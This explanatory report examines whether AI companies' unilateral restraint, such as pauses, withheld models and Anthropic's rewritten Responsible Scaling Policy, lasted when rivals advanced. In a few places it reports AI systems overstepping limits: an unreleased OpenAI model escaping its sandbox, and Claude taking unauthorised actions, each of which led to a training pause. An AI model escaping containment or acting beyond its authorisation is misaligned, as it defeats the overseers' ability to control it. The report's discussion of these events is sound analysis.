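# How AI companies' restraint has fared when competitors moved

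## What it means for an AI company to hold back alone

AI companies sometimes show restraint by deciding, out of caution, not to release, train or improve a model when they could. Restraint is unilateral when a company chooses it without any agreement or law that holds its rivals to the same. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google have all held something back since 2019, and all three later went ahead with something they had held back, in several cases soon after a competitor had moved. Establishing whether the competitor's move was the cause is harder than the order of events suggests, and people disagree partly because they use the same words for different things.

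### Training, release and safety frameworks

Developers begin training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, by running huge amounts of text through it so that it learns to predict what comes next. This stage is called pretraining. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview that it can last months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The developer then fine-tunes the model. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic graders score the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Next, the company and outside groups test the model for dangers. The company can then release it to everyone at once or use a staged release, which starts with a few users or weaker versions.

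The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time, and a company pushes it by building or releasing a more capable one. A company's lead is the time its closest rival would need to match its best model.

A safety framework is a company's published policy that requires specific safeguards when its models have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It sets out numbered sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, which get stricter as the number rises. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex under this framework as its first "high capability" model for cybersecurity.

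### Four kinds of restraint

The most visible way for an AI company to hold back alone is to withhold a product. A draft Anthropic announcement that leaked in March 2026 described a new model, Mythos, which the company feared hackers could use for large-scale attacks. According to Fortune, Anthropic planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code. But a company that keeps a model from its customers can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic has since committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model this way. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside the company appears to check whether it waits.

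A company can also stay behind the frontier on purpose, releasing nothing more capable than what the public can already get elsewhere. The closest example, though imperfect, is the early history of Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it explained that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. Some gap remained, so the passage doesn't settle whether Anthropic meant to stay behind or only to avoid being far ahead.

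A company can also promise in writing to pause under stated conditions, which is called a pause commitment. The company gives up nothing unless those conditions arise. Semafor described Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Some frameworks also contain an escape clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones.

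Stopping or delaying a training run reduces a company's lead most directly, since rivals can keep training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI did this in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

### Commitments, intentions and impressions

Several of the disputes are about what a company had committed to. A commitment is a statement that the company will act in a certain way, definite enough that someone could later identify a breach. A stated intention is weaker because it describes only what the company currently plans or wants, which can change. An impression is what listeners came away believing, whatever the speaker's exact words.

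In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it did not publish most of its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This described a publishing practice and the wish behind it. The company also said it planned to make commitments, checkable from outside, to develop models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. That plan to pause if it fell short became a commitment six months later, with the RSP.

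Commitments known only through people's impressions are the hardest to establish. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Some people at Anthropic remember a looser strategy of thinking carefully about each release, and both accounts could be honest reports of the same conversations.

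A company that drops a commitment owes an explanation for going back on its word, while one that drops an intention may only have changed its mind. If people only had the impression that a company would hold back, the question is whether the company encouraged that impression and whether it corrected it. In September 2026, Amodei was more careful to separate commitments from proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one step, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, as something Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to" immediately. It presents the other two steps, limits on the pace of progress agreed within democratic countries and then globally, as proposals that needed other parties.

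### Why rivals matter

Holding back alone most obviously threatens a company's revenue. A company that slows down risks losing customers to a competitor's more capable model, according to a September report on the training pauses by Fortune (2026). Such a loss would hurt Anthropic because its income depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which covers the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The big cloud companies that supply its computing also sell competing models, the article adds. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it noncancelable, so Anthropic would still owe that money during a pause.

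The evidence on funding is more mixed. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures reproduced by thezvi, so it had little immediate need to raise more. Investors might still punish a slowdown. When OpenAI paused, Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that it was hard to imagine a publicly traded company doing the same without a strong market reaction. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced a training delay on 30 November, and the stock closed that day up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise can't be credited to the delay. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors saw a six-week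 delay as a disaster.

Restraint can help or hurt a company's ability to attract and keep staff. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the prospectus lists failure to keep key employees among the risks to the business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that caution helps with recruiting. He says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that after a few of them told the companies they had turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this claim, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Some researchers presumably also want to work on the best models, which a company that holds back may not have. Anthropic has another reason not to fall behind, since it argued in 2023 that serious safety research needs access to frontier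 models.

Together, these pressures make restraint a collective action problem, in which all the companies might gain if they all held back, but each fears losing if it holds back alone. If each lowers its standards because the others do, the result is a race to the bottom. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

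### Chronology, 2018 to November 2026

- April 2018: OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level general AI first.
- 2019: OpenAI calls its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, the earliest case on the list that Tech Trenches compiled.
- Spring 2022: Anthropic trains the first Claude and keeps it for research.
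- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which reportedly sets off a "code red" at Google, where the conversational model LaMDA has stayed out of general release.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, for selected testers first, as Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, launches a chatbot in its Bing search engine.
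- March 2023: Anthropic explains why it has begun deploying Claude.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the RSP.
- March 2024: Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus, and people who thought it had promised not to push the frontier object.
- April 2025: OpenAI writes an escape clause into its Preparedness Framework.
- July 2025: OpenAI delays a model meant for free download, for the second time that summer, to run more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*.
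- February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, Semafor reports.
- February to June 2026: Anthropic holds back Mythos and, in Amodei's words as Tech Trenches quotes them, gives up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".
- August 2026: OpenAI pauses frontier training.
- By 1 September 2026: Anthropic discloses that it paused some training after Claude had taken unauthorised actions, and that it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).
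- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to slow down.
- 1 October 2026: OpenAI resumes training its most capable models, 11 days after a second pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

### Four questions for each episode

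On a quick reading, the cases in the list seem to show caution giving way under competition, then reviving at the end. Four questions help to check whether each case fits that pattern.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company really held something back. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it delayed in November, as the newsletter Tech Trenches complains. The newsletter accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

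*Was the reason safety?* Companies often delay models for other reasons. Anthropic once expected to release a model called Opus 3.5 in 2024, then stopped giving a date. The Decoder covered this alongside the delays and disappointing results that other developers were reportedly having, and nothing in its account suggests that Anthropic was being cautious. A company can also have safety and commercial motives for the same decision. Better protection against model theft keeps a model away from criminals, but it also keeps a very expensive asset away from competitors.

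Whether a rival moved first depends mostly on when the company made its decision, but usually only the announcement is public. For example, Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, but that order would be misleading if Google had already decided to launch before ChatGPT appeared.

Whether the rival's move caused the change depends on what the company would have done, and when, had the rival stayed still. The company's own explanation is evidence, but not the best kind. Semafor's account of the reasoning for the February 2026 rewrite includes an Anthropic executive's remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". That may be what happened, but a company that had tired of the promise for other reasons would want to say the same thing. Restraint can also end because it has served its purpose. OpenAI says that it restarted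 in October after testing its defences and fixing the flaws it found.

A change counts as a collapse under competition only if the answer to all four questions is yes. This standard is strict, and a company that doesn't meet it may still be at fault. If it gave up a real safeguard for money when no rival was pressing it, it arguably deserves more blame than a company that gave in to competition. For episodes in which the restraint lasted, it is useful to know whether it did so even after a rival moved.

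The record has three competing explanations. One is that no company can or should hold back alone, because its rivals take its customers and its lead while the technology arrives at about the same time anyway. Another is that the companies chose to stop holding back because they already wanted to, and competition gave them a respectable reason. The third, which Amodei defends, is that one company's restraint can last and do good, because it shows that careful practice is affordable and pressures other companies to copy it.

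## The view that no company can or should hold back alone

A company that holds back alone might run short of money, customers or staff and have to stop. Even if it could continue, holding back might be wrong if its absence from the frontier makes the world more dangerous. People who defend this view tend to make both claims together, but the claims need different evidence. If a cautious company went bankrupt, that would show that it couldn't keep holding back, but not whether the restraint was wise.

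### Whether a company can keep it up

Money is the obvious limit on how long a company can hold back alone. In January 2026 Amodei appeared in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked Amodei whether companies like his, with no larger business behind them, could last until the revenue arrived. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he answered that revenue rises with the capability of the models, and that Anthropic's had grown tenfold in a year, to about $10 billion in 2025. He was confident that Anthropic would do well if it could produce the best models in the areas it focuses on. It couldn't do that during a long pause. A short pause is less of a threat because Anthropic's cash reserves would probably have covered many months of weak sales.

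Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views, he writes that people generally read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect its most capable future models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of having such models within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the defences in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business so much that the effect would be the same. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the strictest of its security levels as "currently not possible". One commenter on Karnofsky's post considers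 the rewrite a broken promise but had long argued that the security goals were out of reach.

Karnofsky argues mainly against a halt lasting years. The delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is only six weeks, and some of the arguments below are weak objections to a delay that short.

### Why a company should not try

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, gives a short form of the argument. It argues that the overall risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all developers do, so making one company's models safe doesn't make the world safe. If one company paused to put safeguards in place while others went on training and releasing models without strong ones, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to bring the benefits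 of AI to the public, and the world could end up less safe than if it had carried on. Anthropic concludes that it can't commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and it separates these from the measures it plans to take whatever others do.

Anthropic claims only that the world "could" become less safe if a careful company stops. Stopping removes the danger from that company's future models, so overall danger rises only if something else gets worse by a larger amount. Careless rivals would have been dangerous anyway, so either they must become more dangerous after the company stops, or the lost safety research must outweigh the danger the company was adding. Anthropic estimates neither effect in the policy, and it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

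In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says more about what a company loses by leaving the frontier. He argues that a competitive company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy. It can also attract staff by being responsible, which presses rivals to improve, and use its access to powerful models to gather evidence about the risks. The first point has some support, as Anthropic reports that some other companies now use filters similar to its own to block content related to biological weapons.

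How much this is worth depends on how one expects a catastrophe to be avoided. Karnofsky thinks things have a roughly even chance of going well if humanity stays reckless, and that modest improvements in safety raise that chance. Others think disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures become far better than anything now planned. On that view, cheap filters and better reports achieve very little, so they offset little of the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race.

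### The grey zone

A lone pause might still be useful as a warning. Anthropic once hoped for something similar. When its models reached a dangerous capability, it would put safeguards in place and use the evidence to try to persuade governments and other companies to act.

Karnofsky thinks this hope underestimated a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high. Biology is the best-documented example. Anthropic's models pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that they are harmless. But a model can pass such tests without being much help in making a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In May 2025 the company had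 switched on its stricter safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer show that the risk was low enough. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A company that paused in the grey zone would be stopping over a danger it couldn't demonstrate. Karnofsky expected most people to see this as crying wolf. He thought that in the politics of early 2026, Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would be galvanised and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire.

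This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone, but a weaker reason to carry on. A company that can't rule out that its next model will help someone kill a great many people has reason to wait even if no one else takes notice. The uncertainty can also end abruptly. When OpenAI stopped frontier training in August 2026, it could point to a model that had escaped its sandbox, which outsiders can understand more easily than an inconclusive laboratory trial.

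### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people worried about AI see the companies' collective action problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both talk.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this explains almost nothing about the problem. He said too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may be content to accept a chance of destroying the world for a chance at the most successful business of all time. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, they would say "This is awesome!" and expect to recruit more easily. He wrote again in February 2026 that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he declined to name, would treat a pause as an opportunity.

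The disagreement is about how a rival ranks the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | Rival as Karnofsky describes it |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other company slows down | Best | Best |
| Both slow down | Second | Third |
| Both race | Third | Second |
| It slows down and the other company races | Worst | Worst |

A reluctant rival and an eager one would both race whatever the other company does, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them race. But if offered a joint slowdown with reliable checks, only the reluctant rival would accept. Probably only a government could make the eager one stop.

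Karnofsky also addresses the moral argument that anyone who joins in a harmful activity is part of the problem. He accepts it for something like littering, since everyone would be better off if people who think alike all behaved better. He thinks it fails for AI because Anthropic's decision to leave the race would have little or no connection with what most others decide. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the slowing in itself, but thinks the overall effect would be bad.

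Anthropic attributes the rewrite of its policy to "a collective action problem", but Karnofsky, who led the drafting, writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem at all. The argument about weak protections works on either account, but the remedy differs. If rivals are racing reluctantly, Anthropic should be trying hard to reach an agreement with them. The policy does promise to match other companies' safeguards in some circumstances. Karnofsky describes these promises as an attempt to signal intentions more than a solution, partly because a company knows so little about its competitors' safeguards.

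His account of the rivals is hard to check because it rests on his impression of companies he doesn't name. He also has a big financial stake in Anthropic's success, as 80,000 Hours notes, because his wife co-founded the company and is its president.

### What Kaplan, Amodei and Hassabis said

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the executive who objected to making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." He was speaking to TIME on the day Anthropic published the rewrite, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). His objection was to commitments, and a company that declines to promise a pause can still pause later, so his remark doesn't establish that pausing alone is impossible, or even unwise.

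Outside support for the rewrite has the same limit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, judged it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Someone could accept that argument for candour and still want Anthropic to pause.

Semafor linked Kaplan's remark to recent comments by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Amodei and Hassabis, which it read as suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulatory input. Their comments in Davos were less absolute. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within perhaps one or two years, while Hassabis thought it would take five to ten. Amodei said he would prefer the longer period and asked why the industry couldn't slow down to match it. When Minton Beddoes replied, "Well, you could just slow down," Amodei said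 they couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. But he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work that out.

Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, to give society time to adjust, and that it "would require some coordination". He didn't say what Google would do without coordination.

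Amodei and Karnofsky disagree about which rival makes it impossible to slow down. In January, Amodei thought it was China, and he treated competition among the American companies as something their leaders could settle. Karnofsky was worried about other AI companies that would be glad to see Anthropic stop. Export controls would remove much of the obstacle to restraint if Amodei was right, but they wouldn't be enough if Karnofsky was.

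### How close the rivals are, and what a pause would cost

All versions of the argument assume that someone is close behind. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that Hassabis put China's technology just months behind the United States'. Amodei sees a similar gap among the leading American companies. With gaps that small, a company that stopped for two years would almost certainly fall far behind, but one with a three-month lead could stop for a month and still be ahead. Karnofsky accepts something like this, writing that it isn't "totally implausible" that a few developers far ahead of the rest could slow AI development by some amount.

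The assumption that rivals would carry on regardless is less secure. The heads of two leading companies had just said in public that they would like more time. Later in 2026 Hassabis went further in an essay, which Semafor covered in *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. He proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the companies would coordinate a slowdown. Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that these rivals are more reluctant than eager to race. Even so, a single eager company close behind might be enough to defeat the plan.

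A company that stopped training would not lose its influence all at once, because it would keep its staff and existing models and could go on studying and selling those models until they fell behind. Karnofsky points out that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He uses this to explain why Anthropic should stay competitive, but it is also an argument for pausing briefly while ahead.

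Another problem is that any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning to keep going. If several do, none of them stops, even if all of them would have agreed to stop together.

### When a lone pause might be right

Karnofsky writes that pausing alone could be the best option for a company in some future situation, as a way to "sound the alarm", and that there could be moral grounds for it apart from its consequences. Whether a pause would work depends on the evidence of danger the company could present and on the political climate. He also wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked achievable.

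He opposes promising in advance to pause alone. He has very little confidence that anyone could write down the right conditions, and he particularly objects to a promise that takes effect when a company first believes its systems are dangerous, since it will probably reach that belief well before it can convince anyone else. He has a private document on when he thinks a lone pause would be warranted, and says he may turn it into a public one. Until he or the company publishes such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has reached the point where he would want it to stop, and the people who decide will be those with the most to lose from stopping.

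## The view that the companies chose to stop holding back

Some critics think the AI companies had more freedom than they admit. On this view, the companies wanted to build and sell the most capable models, held back while they had little to lose by it, and blamed their rivals when they had more to lose. Most of the detailed criticism is of Anthropic, because it promised more than the others. Even its harshest critics tend to think its rivals are worse, but they don't accept that as a defence.

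### What a cautious reputation was worth

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they said they wanted to put safety first, and many people who worried about AI supported them. Some advised engineers to apply, and a few rich ones invested. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz joined the first funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, later paid $500 million for non-voting shares. The critics complain that Anthropic took the staff, money and goodwill, then dropped the caution that had attracted them.

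Ruben Bloom, who works on the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company had committed not to push the frontier. People still dispute whether it had made that commitment. Later, he says, the reassurance was based on the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, and "That too has caved." Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks this gave them "social license" to work there and grow rich. Both men's posts appear in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also had the impression that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, and argues that the company should have known people were making major life decisions based on that impression.

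The evidence that caution brought in money is weaker. Tallinn believes the founders could easily have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He guesses that they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He finds it plausible that sympathetic investors helped with early recruiting, but he isn't sure. An investor with misgivings has some reason to believe his money made little difference, but other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did raise money from ordinary venture capitalists.

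Karnofsky has said he is surprised by how few specific accounts he has seen of who promised what, and who made important plans based on those promises. Bloom and Habryka report conversations without naming the employees involved. Their accounts support each other, but an outsider can't check them.

### Promises the company could rewrite

A promise to pause is most useful when the company would rather continue, but that is also when the company has the most reason to change the promise. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the board. Critics doubt that this process constrains the company much. The trust's appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and one critic looked for signs that he cared much about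 AI catastrophe and found none. thezvi doesn't see why he should have much confidence in the trust either.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) had already raised doubts before the rewrite. It reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining the next level of safeguards, despite an early promise to do so. A spokesperson called the original policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision made the previous October. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny.

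Karnofsky thinks such policies have to be revisable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He expected the first version of a new kind of policy to need major changes, and wants people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He rejects the idea that the company can revise its promises whenever it likes, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took effect a year later.

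That year of work shows that the rewrite was laborious, but not that anyone outside the company could have stopped it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the rewrite as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage, now that the prospects for regulation and cooperation are worse than the company had expected. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

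Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy regardless of the consequences. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks dropping it was right, though he also thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause. thezvi is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had broken the old rules, but he argues that breaking a promise damages trust even when there is a good reason for it. He now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent, and thinks cooperation between companies, and with governments, has become harder.

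Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, wrote that he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to learn from being surprised in the same direction each time. That request depends on his having been right in advance. Someone who searched for a written prediction by Yudkowsky that the policy was empty couldn't find one, though another person remembers him making such predictions aloud in 2024, in front of Anthropic staff. But people can make the case for distrust without relying on his foresight, since anyone can compare the old policy with the new one.

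### Adding a racer

A company that joins a race to make it safer also adds another competitor. Critics trace this problem to OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei argued that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but delay its release. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Many colleagues doubted the plan, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted to use all the chips at once, to lengthen OpenAI's lead and gain time to make the models safe.

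The plan depended on OpenAI holding back the result, but OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, apparently against Amodei's wishes, and its published papers showed other researchers what larger models could do. One critic, who calls Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, guesses that OpenAI's work as a whole brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He argues that no other company was ready to train such a model on so much text, and that Google's executives declined to invest much more even after seeing GPT-3. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 rejects much of this history and considers Hao unreliable on Anthropic, but hasn't published a detailed rebuttal.

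Some defenders of fast scaling also worried about a "hardware overhang". If developers waited while chips improved and piled up, someone could later use them all to make a sudden, dangerous leap, so steady progress now might be safer. The critic answers that any company in a race could say this. He adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument and then sought huge investments in new chip factories, which would make a larger leap possible.

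Tallinn's defence of his investment is more modest. He invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He reasons that prominent founders will find money anyway, that he can give away more when he is richer, and that safety work needs his donations most if AI advances quickly. He accepts that it is fair to ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as he does also invested. He also admits he can't be sure whether the safety work he has funded makes up for the development he has helped. Another wealthy sympathiser turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval or become biased in its favour.

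The same disagreement applies to people who take jobs at the company. Karnofsky's claim that progress would slow only slightly without them is plausible if worried people are easy to replace. Hao's account of GPT-3 is evidence that, at least once, a few of them were hard to replace.

A cautious company at the frontier can also influence what others do. Even thezvi credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks. Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to have such frameworks and follow them. A company far behind the frontier would probably have had less influence.

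Critics point to an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic lobbied against letting the state punish poor precautions before a disaster had happened or was imminent, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices. By one critic's count, legislators met five of its nine requests in full and three in part. Anthropic then wrote the governor a letter that was mildly favourable but didn't formally support the bill. Some of the bill's backers still thought the letter helped. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

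Anthropic's opposition to the bill is hard to square with its claim that it can't hold back because its rivals won't, since the law would have bound its American rivals too. Anthropic may have thought the bill was badly designed, but fear of being the only company to slow down doesn't explain its opposition. Its position has since changed a lot. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants regulators to have the power to block the training or release of models with unacceptable risks.

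### When saying it helps make it true

If the company best known for caution says that nobody can stop alone, other companies have less reason to try. An executive considering a delay may conclude that it would achieve nothing, and employees who want one can no longer cite that company as an example. thezvi expects the rewrite to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden those who want to go ahead regardless. "Endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences," he writes.

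How much damage this does depends on how eager rivals are to race. An eager rival, of the kind Karnofsky describes, would race whatever Anthropic said, but a reluctant one might have been open to persuasion. Karnofsky also thinks the message is true. He argues that if companies won't pause on their own, it is better for governments to know that they can't leave the matter to companies. His critics reply that Anthropic should then say this much more loudly, because what the companies say helps determine whether governments act.

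KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Since he thinks a halt is undesirable, he isn't continuing only because rivals force him to. But he does want to go more slowly, so competition may still explain the company's speed.

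### Telling a choice from a necessity

The clearest sign that a company chose to drop its restraint would be doing so when no rival was close, and OpenAI's work on GPT-3 is the nearest example. In 2019 OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. It was soon building a far bigger model, although no other company was ready to, according to the critic who calls Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists. But Amodei feared that reckless competitors would build one first if OpenAI waited. The decision was therefore influenced by a forecast of competition, which is harder to check than a rival's actual model and easier to use as an excuse.

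Anthropic's rewrite is a more mixed case. thezvi thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead at the time, although its rivals were close behind. The old policy had an escape clause, but Anthropic removed the commitment without invoking that clause. Karnofsky says the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and wasn't a response to high risk from current systems or a sudden loss of hope in regulation. He thus presents the rewrite as a choice, and defends it as a good one. Kaplan put more weight on competitors. Karnofsky acknowledges that people inside the company tell different stories about what changed, and believes they are being honest.

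Competition also doesn't explain secrecy well, since announcing a change doesn't slow training. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. One critic found that Anthropic dropped this promise from later versions without mentioning it in the list of changes. Anthropic also had some departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or revealing that they had agreed not to. It moved to end the practice in 2024, after OpenAI's similar agreements caused a scandal and an outsider exposed Anthropic's. These episodes don't show why Anthropic trained or released any particular model, but both are reasons not to rely on its explanations alone.

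The dropped financial promise also matters because Anthropic might have been unable to afford a long pause in 2026, partly due to the huge computing contracts it had chosen to sign. Anthropic could answer that it would have fallen behind and lost its influence without so much computing power. That may be true, but it means the company accepted that stopping would be much harder.

One critic also argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, they would sometimes have become stricter, but that their changes of mind kept bringing them closer to OpenAI's behaviour. Competitive pressure would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from it whether they chose to change or had to.

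Anthropic did hold back in the delay of November 2026. According to Mathur, Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays "costly". If a newly listed company with close rivals could do this, some restraint was possible, as the critics had said. The delay also counts against their suspicion that Anthropic holds back only when it has little to lose. In April, thezvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, but six weeks is probably too short to make him do so.

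## The view that one company's restraint can last and do good

Some people think an AI company can make the world safer by holding back alone, at least for a while. Amodei defends a mild version of this view, in which a company keeps building frontier models but takes more care than it has to. Others want a company to stop building them altogether. Defenders of either position need to explain how one company's caution could change what its rivals do.

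Amodei's explanation is a "Race to the Top", which the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes as showing that a responsible practice is workable, then relying on pressure from recruits, and sometimes from customers and the media, to make other companies copy it. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that a company further back still has some influence.

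In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers that footnote important and thinks Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards far more capable AI as well as to copy its safety practices. If a company can set an example from second place, that weakens Anthropic's argument that a company that pauses gives up its ability to do good, at least if it falls behind by months rather than years.

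### When holding back costs little enough to last

Hardly anyone claims that a company can hold back alone in all circumstances. A real lead helps. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in their assessment for GovAI that, under its rewritten policy, Anthropic will go beyond its basic safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

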